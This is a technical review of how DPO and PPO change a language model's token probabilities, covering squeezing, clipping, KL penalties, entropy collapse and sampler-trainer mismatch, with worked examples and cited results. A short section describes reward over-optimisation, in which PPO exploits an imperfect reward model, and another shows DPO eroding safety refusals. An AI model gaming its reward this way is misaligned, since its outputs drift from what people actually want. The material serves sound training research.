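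This drift is harder to observe directly in language models. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback. The logarithm of the summed probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses declined steadily under DPO, and they conclude that probability moved to responses outside the distribution of the data. But the drop in these two responses frees almost no probability, so the conclusion also assumes that similar responses became less likely. Cho and colleagues consider this likely, and it is supported by Ren and Sutherland's runs, where rephrasings also became less likely. The measurement doesn't identify which responses gained probability.

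"Out of distribution" also doesn't necessarily mean harmful, because responses outside the preference data include both correct answers in new words and gibberish.

### Repetition

The lost probability can do harm by moving to repetitive text. Ren argues that squeezing can get a model stuck repeating very common tokens and phrases. This is consistent with the rise of the greedy curve under DPO and with the finding in *Gradient-Gated DPO* that probability concentrated on high-confidence outputs in Pythia-410M.

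A small increase in a model's confidence can make a repetition loop much longer. If a model that has just written a phrase repeats it with probability 0.9, it will write the phrase ten times on average before moving on. At 0.99, the average is a hundred.

Still, repetition alone doesn't prove that a negative gradient caused it. *DharmaOCR* (2026) attributes such loops to several interacting factors, including ordinary maximum-likelihood training, repetition in the training text and the decoding method. Comparing samples from before and after DPO under the same decoding settings would at least show whether DPO made the loops more common.

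### Why instruction tuning can still improve

Models trained with DPO often follow general instructions better, even though the likelihood of the chosen responses tends to fall here too. Razin and colleagues take this as a sign that displacement in this setting is often benign. On IFEval, a test with 541 instructions, Cho and colleagues' small Qwen model scored 23.03 after SFT and 25.25 after DPO. However, the falling likelihoods they plotted came from a different model, trained in a much longer run on less data. In the DPO-Shift experiments, the likelihood fell and MT-Bench scores rose in the same models.

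The most likely reason is that some requests have many more acceptable answers than others. A request for a workout plan has many good responses, so a model that moves away from the recorded one will probably land on another. An unsafe request mainly leads to either refusal or compliance, and the first few words of the response usually determine which. A loss of probability that would leave the workout plan just as good can therefore turn a refusal into compliance.

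The rejected response also tends to be more informative in instruction data than in pairs of refusals. If it is worse because it ignores part of the request, lowering its probability discourages other answers with that fault, much as rephrasings of rejected answers became less likely in Ren and Sutherland's runs. Two refusals of the same request may differ only in wording, and what they most clearly share is that they refuse.

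## Why DPO can keep pushing the rejected response down

The DPO loss sets no limit on how far the rejected response's probability can fall. For one pair, the loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)), which keeps shrinking as the margin grows. The margin depends only on the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' log-ratios. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that such a loss controls the ratio of the two responses' probabilities but doesn't keep either probability close to its value under the reference model. The loss can therefore keep shrinking as the rejected response's log-probability falls, whether the chosen response's log-probability rises, stays the same or falls more slowly.

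### An optimum at an infinite margin

If labellers would disagree about a pair, the loss has a finite optimum. Let q be the share of labellers who would pick y+. Averaged over their choices, the loss is −q·log σ(margin) − (1 − q)·log σ(−margin), which is lowest when

margin = log(q / (1 − q))

Dividing the margin by beta gives the log-ratio gap, Δ(y+) − Δ(y−), in nats:

| Share picking y+ | Best margin | Gap at a beta of 0.1 |
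|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.1 | 11 nats |
| 95% | 2.9 | 29 nats |
| 99% | 4.6 | 46 nats |
| 100% | Infinite | Infinite |

Preference datasets often record a single label per pair. Training then treats every preference as certain, even when a second labeller might have preferred the other response.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) summarises Azar and colleagues' argument that an infinite margin requires the rejected response to have a probability of zero at any beta. Beta sets the strength of the KL penalty, which should keep the model near the reference model, but it has no influence on how far the rejected response's probability should fall. Azar and colleagues' remedy, IPO, gives the margin a finite target.

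No run reaches an infinite margin. Conflicting preference labels on similar pairs limit the margins, because the same parameters determine both. Progress also slows because DPO gives a pair less weight in the gradient as its margin grows. If each step widened the margin in proportion to that weight, plain gradient descent at large margins would need about 2.7 times as many steps for each unit of margin as for the previous one. Without conflicting labels, the optimal margin is infinite, so only this slowing and the end of the run limit how far the rejected response's log-likelihood can fall.

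### The strength of the brake

The slowing comes from the factor σ(−margin) in the gradient. How quickly it takes effect depends on beta:

| Log-ratio gap | Weight at beta 0.01 | Weight at beta 0.1 | Weight at beta 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20 nats | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.00005 |
| 50 nats | 0.38 | 0.007 | About 10^−11 |
| 100 nats | 0.27 | 0.00005 | About 10^−22 |

With β at the common setting of 0.1, the push has lost nearly 99% of its initial strength by the time the gap reaches 50 nats. It has lost only a quarter at the same gap if β is 0.01.

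However, the brake depends only on the gap, which measures changes since the reference model and ignores how unlikely the rejected response was to begin with. A clumsy answer from another model might start at a log-probability of −400 nats, and DPO would still push it down at full strength. Pushing down such unlikely responses squeezes probability the most.

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that, in models that take images as well as text, DPO's sigmoid weight doesn't do enough to limit the push on moderately easy rejected responses, where σ(margin) lies between 0.8 and 0.99. At a beta of 0.1, that means gaps of about 14 to 46 nats. The paper's method, CW-DPO, shrinks the rejected response's part of the margin when its tokens are already improbable. On image captioning with a 72-billion-parameter model, replacing this adaptive weight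 with a constant lowered the score on CIDEr, a measure of caption quality, only from 142.6 to 141.5. Putting the easiest rejected responses back into the training data lowered it further, to 137.4. The ablation therefore supports leaving out answers that were never plausible more than it supports finely adjusting how hard the others are pushed down.

Adam and related optimisers, which are usually used to train language models, also weaken the slowing effect of the factor σ(−margin). They divide each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size. If the gradient from every pair shrinks to a tenth, the steps shrink at first, then recover as the running average falls. The factor still shifts training from pairs with large margins to pairs with small ones. But once most margins are large, it does much less to slow training overall, and the learning-rate schedule has to do that instead.

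### The 3D-properties argument

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) argue in *3D-Properties* that the push on the rejected response grows as its probability approaches zero, rather than just weakening too slowly. They derive three properties of DPO from this: the rejected response's likelihood drops drastically, training degrades into merely suppressing that response, and probability disperses onto responses that appear in no pair.

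Their argument starts from the derivatives of the loss with respect to the two probabilities:

∂loss/∂π(y−) = β·σ(−margin) / π(y−)

∂loss/∂π(y+) = −β·σ(−margin) / π(y+)

The derivative for the rejected response is larger than the one for the chosen response by a factor of π(y+)/π(y−), so the imbalance grows as the two probabilities move apart. As π(y−) approaches zero with π(y+) fixed, the weight σ(−margin) shrinks roughly in proportion to π(y−)^β. With a beta below 1, this is too slow to offset the division by π(y−), and the rejected response's derivative goes to infinity. The chosen response's derivative goes to zero. Yan and colleagues conclude that DPO can no longer raise the chosen response's probability, which then tends to fall along with the rejected one's because the two responses share many tokens. The lost probability goes to unseen responses.

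Yan and colleagues illustrated this with a three-layer network that assigns probabilities to ten possible responses for each of four prompts. Four responses served as chosen, four as rejected, and the other two were unseen, meaning they appeared in no pair. Every chosen and rejected response started at a probability of 0.12. During DPO, the chosen responses became more likely at first, but later declined while the unseen responses gained probability. In their plots, the derivative axis runs up to 10^38 and the likelihood axis down to 10^−38.

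The chosen response's likelihood does fall late in training, but a vanishing derivative can't explain this, because without an upward push the likelihood would just stay where it was. Something must push it down, and in this network that push has to come through shared weights, since the likelihood would have kept rising if the logits could change independently.

### The same push in logit space

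Training changes the probability of a response only through the logits. For a one-token response, a tiny rise in the token's logit raises its probability by π(1 − π) times as much. By the chain rule, the downward push on the rejected token's logit is

(β·σ(−margin) / π(y−)) × π(y−)·(1 − π(y−)) = β·σ(−margin)·(1 − π(y−))

The division by π(y−) has cancelled. What remains can never exceed beta. Suppose the rejected token starts at 0.1, the chosen token keeps its reference probability, and beta is 0.1:

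| Rejected token's probability | Derivative with respect to the probability | Push on the logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.045 |
| 10^−4 | 334 | 0.033 |
| 10^−7 | 200,000 | 0.020 |
| 10^−10 | 110 million | 0.011 |
| 10^−13 | 59 billion | 0.006 |

As the derivative in the middle column grows rapidly, the push on the logit weakens, but very slowly. Once the margin is large, the push is roughly proportional to the rejected probability raised to the power beta. With beta = 0.1, a thousandfold fall in that probability only halves the push, since 1,000^(−0.1) is about 0.50.

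In a longer response, the same cancellation happens at every token, with the token's own probability replacing π(y−) in the last bracket. Yan and colleagues do this calculation in an appendix and find that the token-level gradients of the two responses have the same scale. They maintain that the 3D-properties still affect the model through its step-by-step generation of text, but they don't derive how.

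A large derivative with respect to a probability is a poor warning sign, because full-length answers normally have tiny probabilities. A probability of 10^−38, or −87 nats, is unremarkable for such an answer. For a rejected response at −100 nats, the derivative is about 10^42 on the first step of an ordinary DPO run, before anything could have gone wrong.

Cho and colleagues likewise blame the division by π(y−) for "unbounded updates and numerical issues" in DPO. The cancellation rules this out. Training code doesn't divide by the probability of a response either, since it works with sums of log-probabilities. The gradient with respect to the weights could still become large if the logits became very sensitive to the weights, but a small π(y−) alone isn't a reason to expect that.

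A milder imbalance remains because the factor 1 − p weakens the push on a chosen token as it becomes certain, but does not weaken the push on a rejected token as it becomes unlikely. Once the chosen tokens are nearly certain, the margin can keep growing almost only if the rejected response becomes less likely. DPO can therefore end up mainly pushing the rejected response down. This push is bounded and fades slowly, but never reaches zero.

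### The 3D-properties in language models

To test whether the properties appear in real models, Yan and colleagues trained Baichuan2 models with 13 and 33 billion parameters on maths problems for one epoch. They used both on-policy and off-policy responses. For the on-policy ones, GPT-4 picked the best and worst of eight answers from the 33B model. The off-policy chosen responses were the dataset's solutions, and a smaller Qwen model wrote the off-policy rejected ones. The table gives the change in average log-probability per token (chosen, then rejected) and the share of test answers that earned full marks, averaged over two test sets.

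| Chosen and rejected from | 13B: change | 13B: full marks | 33B: change | 33B: full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | 32.2% | – | 44.5% |
| Baichuan2 and Baichuan2 | −0.050, −0.059 | 37.1% | −0.003, −0.004 | 47.5% |
| Dataset and Baichuan2 | +0.051, −0.306 | 32.9% | +0.158, −0.073 | 44.2% |
| Baichuan2 and Qwen | +0.068, −0.174 | 28.3% | +0.002, −0.313 | 44.5% |
| Dataset and Qwen | +0.085, −0.116 | 26.8% | +0.057, −0.078 | 46.6% |

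Yan and colleagues emphasise that the on-policy pairs gave the best scores and the smallest fall in the rejected response's likelihood, and they conclude that a slower fall protects the model. But among the other three 13B runs, the model scored better the further that likelihood fell. The data sources differ in quality as well as in how much probability the model gives their responses, so we can't isolate the effect of the fall from these scores.

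The results for the chosen responses fit the theory even less well. If pushing down the rejected response eventually lowers the likelihood of the chosen one too, the chosen response should fall most where the rejected one falls most. But the chosen response became less likely only in the on-policy runs, where the rejected response hardly changed and the models improved most. It became more likely in the other six runs. When the chosen responses were dataset solutions, the 33B model's log-likelihood for them rose by more than twice as much as its log-likelihood for its own rejected answers fell.

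The drastic drop has better support, since the rejected response moved further than the chosen one in seven of the eight runs. These likelihoods don't show whether any probability shifted to unseen responses. The "on-policy" label fits the 13B model only loosely, because it trained on the 33B model's answers and assigned them considerably lower likelihoods than the 33B model did.

### Curvature and sharpness-aware minimisation

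A bounded push can still change the model's predictions unevenly. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, describe this using the curvature of the loss. They use the same softmax model with fixed features that Ren and Sutherland used to analyse the squeezing effect. In this model they track the residual, which is the probability vector minus the one-hot vector of the token that training pushes up or down.

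The curvature is a matrix H of second derivatives with respect to the logits, with p_i(1 − p_i) on the diagonal and −p_i·p_j elsewhere. Its eigenvectors are directions in logit space that can be followed separately, and each eigenvalue λ measures the curvature along one of them. After a small step of size s, the residual's component along such a direction is multiplied by

1 − s·λ for a push up

1 + s·λ for a push down

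Upward pushes therefore shrink the residual, while downward pushes make it grow, fastest in the directions with the highest curvature. For the four-token vocabulary with probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, the eigenvalues are about 0.33, 0.12, 0.01 and zero, with the zero belonging to the direction that adds the same constant to every logit. The direction with the highest curvature raises token 1's logit and mainly lowers token 2's. Growth in this direction moves probability from token 2 to token 1, which is the squeezing effect.

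This growth is also limited. The residual's length can't exceed √2, which is the limit in Li's formula for the size of an update, and the curvature approaches zero as one token's probability approaches 1.

The proposed remedy is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an older method that moves the weights a short distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. For a downward push, this changes the multiplier to roughly 1 + s·(λ − c·λ²), where c is proportional to ρ, so the growth slows most where the curvature is highest. Moving the weights in the opposite direction made the squeezing worse in a toy example with three classes, as the formula predicts.

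Luo and colleagues prove that, for a small enough step, SAM slows the rise of the most likely competing token. They also prove that it slows the fall of the token being pushed down, but this proof assumes that nearly all the probability lies on those two tokens. Both proofs treat upward and downward pushes separately, whereas the practical method perturbs the weights once for the whole DPO loss. Still, likelihoods in GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B changed as predicted. With SAM, the chosen responses became more likely, the rejected ones fell more slowly, and the responses the model was most confident in stopped becoming more likely.

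Ordinary SAM nearly doubles the training time. Luo and colleagues therefore displace only the output layer, which holds 4.6% of the trainable parameters in Pythia-2.8B and 1.8% in Mistral-7B. This version, logits-SAM, added 2–3% to the training time on Pythia and improved the results:

| Test | DPO | DPO with logits-SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, Anthropic-HH: wins against the SFT model | 70.5% | 72.3% |
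| Pythia-2.8B, Anthropic-HH: wins against chosen responses | 56.4% | 60.5% |
| Pythia-2.8B, TL;DR: wins against the SFT model | 84.2% | 89.6% |
| Pythia-2.8B, TL;DR: wins against chosen responses | 34.8% | 36.6% |
| Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 13.1% | 13.9% |
| Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard | 19.0% | 23.1% |
| Mistral-7B, MT-Bench, out of 10 | 5.49 | 5.79 |

These gains depend on ρ. Of the four values that Luo and colleagues tried on Pythia, only 10^−4 improved all four win rates. At 10^−5, two were below plain DPO, and at 10^−2 all four were. SAM is also known to improve generalisation in ordinary supervised learning, so better scores alone don't show that less squeezing produced them. The likelihood curves are more direct evidence that it did.

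Luo and colleagues also repeated the refusal experiment that Razin and colleagues had run on Gemma-2B-IT. The refusal rate on the test prompts was 72.3% before training, 70.8% after DPO and 75.4% with logits-SAM. With about 65 test prompts, those rates correspond to 47, 46 and 49 refusals, which are too close together to mean much. Filtering out half of the pairs by CHES score raised the number of refusals to 51, and combining the filter with logits-SAM raised it to 57, a more convincing difference.

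### Beta, learning rate and number of epochs

A small beta makes the initial push weaker, since beta multiplies the whole gradient, but it also lets the push last much longer. Suppose again that each unit of push widens the gap by a constant amount under plain gradient descent. A run with a beta of 0.01 would need about five times as many steps as one with 0.1 to reach a gap of 20 nats, but only three quarters as many to reach 50 nats and about one-eightieth as many to reach 100. Adam largely removes the small beta's initial disadvantage, so with Adam the 0.01 run would overtake the other earlier. The danger of a small beta should therefore grow with the length of the run.

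That fits the summarisation run in which Pipano and colleagues trained for four epochs with a beta of 0.01 and the summaries got steadily worse after the first epoch. They didn't repeat the run at a higher beta, so we can't tell how much of the decline came from the low beta and how much from the extra epochs.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) gives a theoretical reason to avoid a small beta. In a constructed example, the data omit some possible responses, and a model with limited flexibility wrongly assigns a high reward to one of the missing responses. If beta is below 1/(2·log n), where n is the number of preference pairs, DPO then makes the preferred response less likely than it was under the reference model. For 10,000 pairs, the threshold is 0.054. This threshold is specific to the example, but the example shows how a small beta can amplify a mistake about responses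 outside the data. A large beta, however, limits how much the model can learn from the preferences.

Experiments show no single best value for beta. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, pairs whose responses differ little in reward tend to benefit from a smaller beta. Yan and colleagues call beta the most sensitive setting in DPO, ahead of the learning rate, and settled on 0.1. They also tried a separate, lower beta for the rejected response, which weakens the downward push on it. How much suppression is useful appears to depend on the task. With the chosen response's beta fixed at 0.1, the quality of generated poems peaked when the rejected response's beta was about 0.08 and declined below that, while in maths even 0.01 beat plain DPO.

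A second epoch brought little benefit in Yan and colleagues' runs. By then, the model ranked every maths training pair correctly and the loss was very small, while accuracy on held-out Anthropic-HH pairs improved much more slowly than before. They interpret this as overfitting. At this stage, further training teaches the model little but can still widen the margin. This is not yet collapse, which would show up in the model's own text.

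There is less evidence on the learning rate. Two refusal experiments on Gemma-2B-IT suggest that training settings can matter a lot. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, one epoch of DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8%. Luo and colleagues lowered it only to 77.0%, using a learning rate of 10^−6 and a batch size of 16, half that of the earlier experiment. The comparison doesn't show which setting made the difference.

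## How PPO moves the logits, and how it becomes unstable

PPO penalises tokens that the model has just written, whereas DPO pushes down stored rejected responses. A token with almost no probability rarely appears in a sample, so on average PPO pushes unlikely tokens down far more gently than DPO does. This protection is incomplete, and PPO can also fail in ways that DPO can't.

### One iteration

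The model first writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the software stores the log-probability of each sampled token. Each token's reward includes a KL penalty, and the last token's reward also includes the reward model's score.

The value function turns these rewards into advantages. For each token, PPO takes the token's reward, adds the estimated value after the token and subtracts the estimated value before it. The result is positive if the response went better than expected at that token. The usual method, generalised advantage estimation, also adds the results for later tokens, shrinking them by a factor λ for each token of distance. Lambert gives 0.95 as a common choice of λ. With a beta of 0.1, a three-token response that scores 2 might work out like this:

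| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability minus the reference model's | +0.5 | −0.2 | +1.0 |
| Reward after the penalty | −0.05 | +0.02 | +1.90 |
| Estimated value before the token | 1.5 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Better or worse than expected | +0.85 | −0.68 | +0.20 |
| Advantage | +0.38 | −0.49 | +0.20 |

PPO pushes the second token down even though the response scored well, because the estimated value fell from 2.4 to 1.7 there. DPO instead pushes all the tokens of a response in the same direction. But PPO's per-token signal depends on the accuracy of the value function. If the correct value before the second token were 1.5 rather than 2.4, the token's advantage would be +0.41, and PPO would be pushing it the wrong way.

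The optimiser then takes a few gradient steps on the batch, typically one to four, before the model writes new responses.

### The average push on a logit

When the model samples token c, the update shifts that token's logit by η·A_c·(1 − p_c) and every other logit j by −η·A_c·p_j, as before. To get the average shift of logit j, we weight each possible sample by its probability. Token j comes up with probability p_j, which contributes η·p_j·A_j. Every sample also contributes −η·p_j times its own advantage, and this averages to −η·p_j·Ā, where Ā is the probability-weighted average advantage. So

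average shift of token j's logit = η·p_j·(A_j − Ā)

*Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a more general version of this result for rewards that depend on several samples at once. With a single sample, the general version reduces to this result.

Take the four-token example again, with an advantage of −1 for token 4, 0 for the others and a step size of 1. The average advantage is −0.01:

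| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Average logit shift under sampling | +0.0070 | +0.0020 | +0.0009 | −0.0099 |
| Shift with token 4 as a fixed negative example | +0.70 | +0.20 | +0.09 | −0.99 |

The two rows of shifts have the same pattern, so sampling doesn't remove the squeezing effect. It makes the effect a hundred times weaker, because token 4 comes up only once in a hundred draws. The difference grows as the token becomes less likely. At a probability of one in a million, the average push is about a million times weaker under sampling than with a fixed dataset. In the example, halving token 4's probability takes about 65 average steps under sampling, and halving it again takes nearly twice as many.

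A real update doesn't apply this average at each position. The example gives no push in 99 draws out of 100, and in the other draw it gives token 4 the full −0.99. In long responses, the text before most positions occurs only once in the batch, so those positions get one draw, not 100. If 1% of the tokens in a 500-token response had a probability of 0.01 or less, a negative advantage would push each of those five tokens down almost as hard as DPO would for the same multiplier.

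### What the clip stops

The formula for the average push holds exactly only for the first gradient step on a batch. After that, the model has changed and the responses are slightly out of date. PPO tracks this with a ratio ρ, the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the batch, and maximises

min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

where the clip function replaces values outside the range with the nearest limit. With the common setting of ε = 0.2, the token's own gradient does the following:

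| Advantage | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Pushes up | Pushes up | Stops |
| Negative | Stops | Pushes down | Pushes down |

A penalised token's gradient stops once its log-probability has fallen by 0.22 nats within a batch (ln 0.8 ≈ −0.22), and a rewarded token's gradient stops after a rise of 0.18 nats (ln 1.2 ≈ 0.18). DPO has no such limit for a single token.

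The clip limits the incentive to change a token's probability, but not how far the probability can change. Other tokens' gradients still change the shared weights, which can push a penalised token's ratio well below 0.8, where its own term no longer has any effect. The limit also resets with each batch, so fifty batches could lower the same token by 11 nats without any one of them exceeding it. And since the ratio is exactly 1 at the first gradient step, the clip can't restrain that step, however large it is. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out that clipping can be enabled yet have no effect. According to Lambert, developers of language models often take only one step per batch, so the clip never acts. The Tülu 3 models used four update iterations per batch at 8 and 70 billion parameters, but only one at 405 billion, to keep training stable.

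PPO sets no upper limit on the probability ratio of a penalised token. If the token's probability is ten times what it was when the model wrote the batch, the gradient lowering it is ten times as large. Ordinary updates rarely produce such a large ratio within one batch, but differences between the sampling and training software can.

The clip also allows much larger changes in probability for likely tokens than for unlikely ones, as *BandPO* (2026) shows. With ε = 0.2, a token at 0.01 can move only between 0.008 and 0.012 before its gradient stops, while one at 0.70 can move between 0.56 and 0.84. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou et al., 2026) gives a more extreme comparison. A fall from 0.99 to 0.80 moves 19% of the total probability, but its ratio of 0.81 is within the clip range. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 moves only 1%, but its ratio of 100 is far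 outside the range. The unlikely tokens that the clip restricts most are also the ones that DPO can push down furthest.

Training software usually logs the clip fraction, the share of tokens whose ratio is outside the clipping range. A rising clip fraction means the model is changing a lot within each batch. With only one step per batch, however, the clip fraction should be zero whether or not the run is healthy.

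### The KL penalty and DPO's reference term

PPO and DPO both measure changes against a reference model, but the reference model affects their updates differently. In DPO, it affects only the factor σ(−margin), which is always positive, so for a single pair, DPO never pulls the probabilities back towards the reference model. It pushes them apart more slowly as the margin grows. In experiments on Pythia-2.8B, *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) found that this factor mainly guards against overfitting.

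PPO's penalty can reverse a change. Putting it into the formula for the average push gives

average shift from the penalty = −η·β·p_j·(log-ratio of token j − average log-ratio)

where the log-ratio is the token's log-probability minus the reference model's. Suppose the reference model has the original four probabilities, and training has changed them to 0.803, 0.139, 0.056 and 0.002. With a beta of 0.1 and a step size of 1, the penalty shifts the logits by −0.0086, +0.0055, +0.0028 and +0.0003. It lowers token 1, which gained probability, and raises the other three.

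Token 4 has fallen furthest, but the penalty corrects it least because the model hardly ever samples it. The penalty works well against responses that have become too likely but does little to restore those the model has stopped writing. A stored chosen response could therefore lose a lot of log-likelihood under PPO with little correction from the penalty.

The penalty limits how far the model moves from the reference model over the whole run, while the clip limits how much it changes within one batch. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) argues that combining them this way confines the model to the overlap of two regions, with no good way to trade one limit against the other. In a test on helpfulness, standard PPO beat the starting model 80.9% of the time. A variant with a separate KL penalty for each kind of distance reached 88.4% without the clip and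 90.4% with it. A KL penalty can therefore also limit the size of updates, and it may have worked better than the clip in this test.

### Over-optimising the reward model

A reward model only approximates human judgement, and PPO keeps searching for text that scores well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard finding, published by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in 2023, that optimising hard against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower the score under a better one, even as the imperfect score continues to rise. They also saw this with best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of several responses without changing the language model, so unstable updates can't be the whole explanation.

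DPO has no separate reward model to exploit in this way, although it can raise the likelihood of responses that its data don't cover. In PPO, over-optimisation shows up as a rising reward and a growing KL divergence on newly sampled responses. Successful training produces similar curves, so telling the two apart requires an independent check of quality, such as human ratings.

The size of the KL divergence alone doesn't show whether a run is unstable either. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that in well-tuned runs with a KL penalty, the divergence grows at first and then rises slowly. When an entropy reward replaced the penalty, similar KL values accompanied severe over-optimisation in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, but no immediate collapse in the 1-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models. A KL threshold that is safe for one model may therefore be too high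 for another.

A length limit can also make the reward rise. Lambert warns that if the limit regularly cuts responses off, the reward model scores unfinished text unlike anything it was trained on, and its scores become unpredictable. The usual fix is to score only finished responses and give the rest a fixed penalty.

### Entropy collapse

The entropy of a model's predictions is the average negative log-probability of the tokens it might write next. In entropy collapse, entropy falls so low that the model's samples for a prompt are nearly all alike, so PPO has little to compare. The model can then no longer find better answers by trying different ones, although its text isn't necessarily degenerate and the reward may still be rising.

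For a small step, the logit shifts determine the change:

change in entropy ≈ −covariance of (log-probability, logit shift)

as *The Role of Entropy in Visual Grounding* (2025) derives. Entropy falls when the logits that rise belong mainly to tokens that were already likely. In the four-token example, where entropy starts at 0.83 nats, giving token 1 an advantage of +1 lowers it by about 0.10 nats on average. Giving token 4 an advantage of −1 lowers it by only 0.002. Both updates sharpen the distribution, but the model samples token 1 seventy times as often.

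Entropy collapse in on-policy training should therefore come mainly from pushing likely tokens up, whereas the squeezing effect in DPO comes from pushing unlikely tokens down. The evidence supports this, although most of it comes from training on problems with checkable answers, where developers often drop the KL penalty. The usual algorithm there is GRPO, a relative of PPO that replaces the value function with the average reward of several responses to the same prompt. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of the collapse. *UloRL* (2025) narrows this down to tokens in correct answers that already have very high probability under the model. When training skipped these tokens, entropy rose in all three models tested.

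*ENVS* (2026) cites measurements by Cui and colleagues in which the covariance stayed positive throughout training with PPO, GRPO and two similar algorithms, so each step narrowed the distribution that the next step sampled from. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) objects that Cui and colleagues' estimate is distorted because it treats different contexts as equivalent. The paper also cites evidence that sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, only delays the collapse.

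PPO's repeated updates on the same batch make the problem worse, according to *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026). The paper proves that if every token's ratio stays between 0.8 and 1.2, a batch can lower the entropy by at most 20%. This guarantee is weak because the clip doesn't keep every ratio in that range, and even if it did, ten successive 20% drops would leave only 11% of the original entropy.

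Changing the clip limits affects both entropy and learning speed. Petrenko and colleagues found that entropy stayed stable with a lower limit of 0.8 and an upper limit of 1.28, which lets the probabilities of unlikely tokens rise further. On Qwen3-1.7B, Qi and colleagues instead removed only the lower limit for tokens with a probability under 0.1. The model learned faster at first, but its entropy then collapsed. Removing both limits for these tokens worked best, so strict clipping of unlikely tokens also has a drawback.

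Rounding errors can also reduce entropy. Many training programs round log-probabilities to bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values near −5 are 0.03 apart. Exponentiating the rounding errors makes the probability ratio slightly too high on average. Rewarded tokens therefore reach the upper limit too early and penalised ones reach the lower limit too late, and both effects reduce entropy. Petrenko and colleagues fixed this by keeping the model's outputs in full precision. In their runs, models that kept more entropy during training generally scored higher on the test tasks, though a drop in entropy near the very end made little difference.

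### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

PPO protects unlikely tokens only if the model being trained also generates the text. In practice, one program generates the responses quickly and another computes the gradients. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) explains that the two programs' implementations differ enough to give the same token different probabilities, even with identical weights. Many systems also generate responses with weights that are several updates old.

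The differences between the sampler's and trainer's probabilities are usually tiny, but a few can be large. *LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a multimodal model, describes responses in which one token had a probability above 0.4 in the sampler but only about 0.01 in the trainer, while the other tokens differed by around 0.001. Batches with more such responses tended to have sudden jumps in entropy and gradient size, so a rise in entropy can be a sign of trouble, just as a fall can.

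If that token gets a negative advantage, the outcome depends on which old probability the software uses in the ratio. If it recomputes the probability in the trainer, the ratio starts at 1, and PPO pushes down a token with a probability of 0.01 at nearly full strength. This is the same as the fixed-dataset case, even though PPO is supposed to be on-policy. If the software uses the sampler's probability, the ratio starts at 0.025 and the clip blocks the push. In the reverse mismatch, with 0.01 in the sampler and 0.4 in the trainer, the ratio starts at 40. The clip doesn't cap this ratio for a penalised token, so the push is 40 times its normal strength.

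Averaging over the response would hide large gaps on single tokens. If a token's two probabilities are 0.4 and 0.01, the gap between their logs is 3.7 nats, which adds less than 0.004 to the average gap of a 1,000-token response. It makes more sense to record the largest gap in each response.

Small mismatches can matter too, because they stop the average advantage from cancelling. Suppose every token has an advantage of −1, so none is better than another. Under exact on-policy sampling, the average shift is zero for every logit. If the sampler gives token 4 a probability of 0.02 and token 1 a probability of 0.69, while the trainer gives them 0.01 and 0.70, the average shift becomes −0.01 for token 4 and +0.01 for token 1. This is as large as the shift from a real penalty on token 4 in the earlier example, and it moves the trainer further from the sampler.

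Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, called this term "drift" and tested how well different corrections handle it. They trained Qwen3-0.6B on a number puzzle for 40 steps. The sampler ran in 8-bit precision in one setting and kept the model's initial weights throughout in the other. The untrained model solved 8.2% of the test puzzles, and exact on-policy training raised this to 46.5%.

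| Method | 8-bit sampler | Sampler with initial weights |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient without correction | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| PPO, with ratios measured from the trainer | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| Importance sampling | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Importance sampling that also removes the drift | 46.0% | 32.0% |

When the sampler used the initial weights, PPO ended up worse than no training. The sampler kept producing tokens that the trainer had already made unlikely, so the pushes on them no longer faded. Importance sampling makes them fade again by multiplying each push by the trainer's probability divided by the sampler's (capped at 2 here). Li and colleagues attribute the severity of the failure to a feedback loop, in which errors from old samples enlarge the next update and make the samples even more outdated. These runs were short and used plain gradient descent. Marek and Ryabinin had earlier found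 that PPO could train with an outdated sampler, and Li and colleagues attribute the different outcome to which probabilities PPO uses to compute its ratios.

Qi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the ratios by fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 maths problems that it could already sometimes solve. Training stayed stable when they limited each update relative to the sampler's probabilities. When they instead used probabilities recomputed in the trainer, the mismatch between the sampler's and trainer's probabilities grew and performance collapsed.

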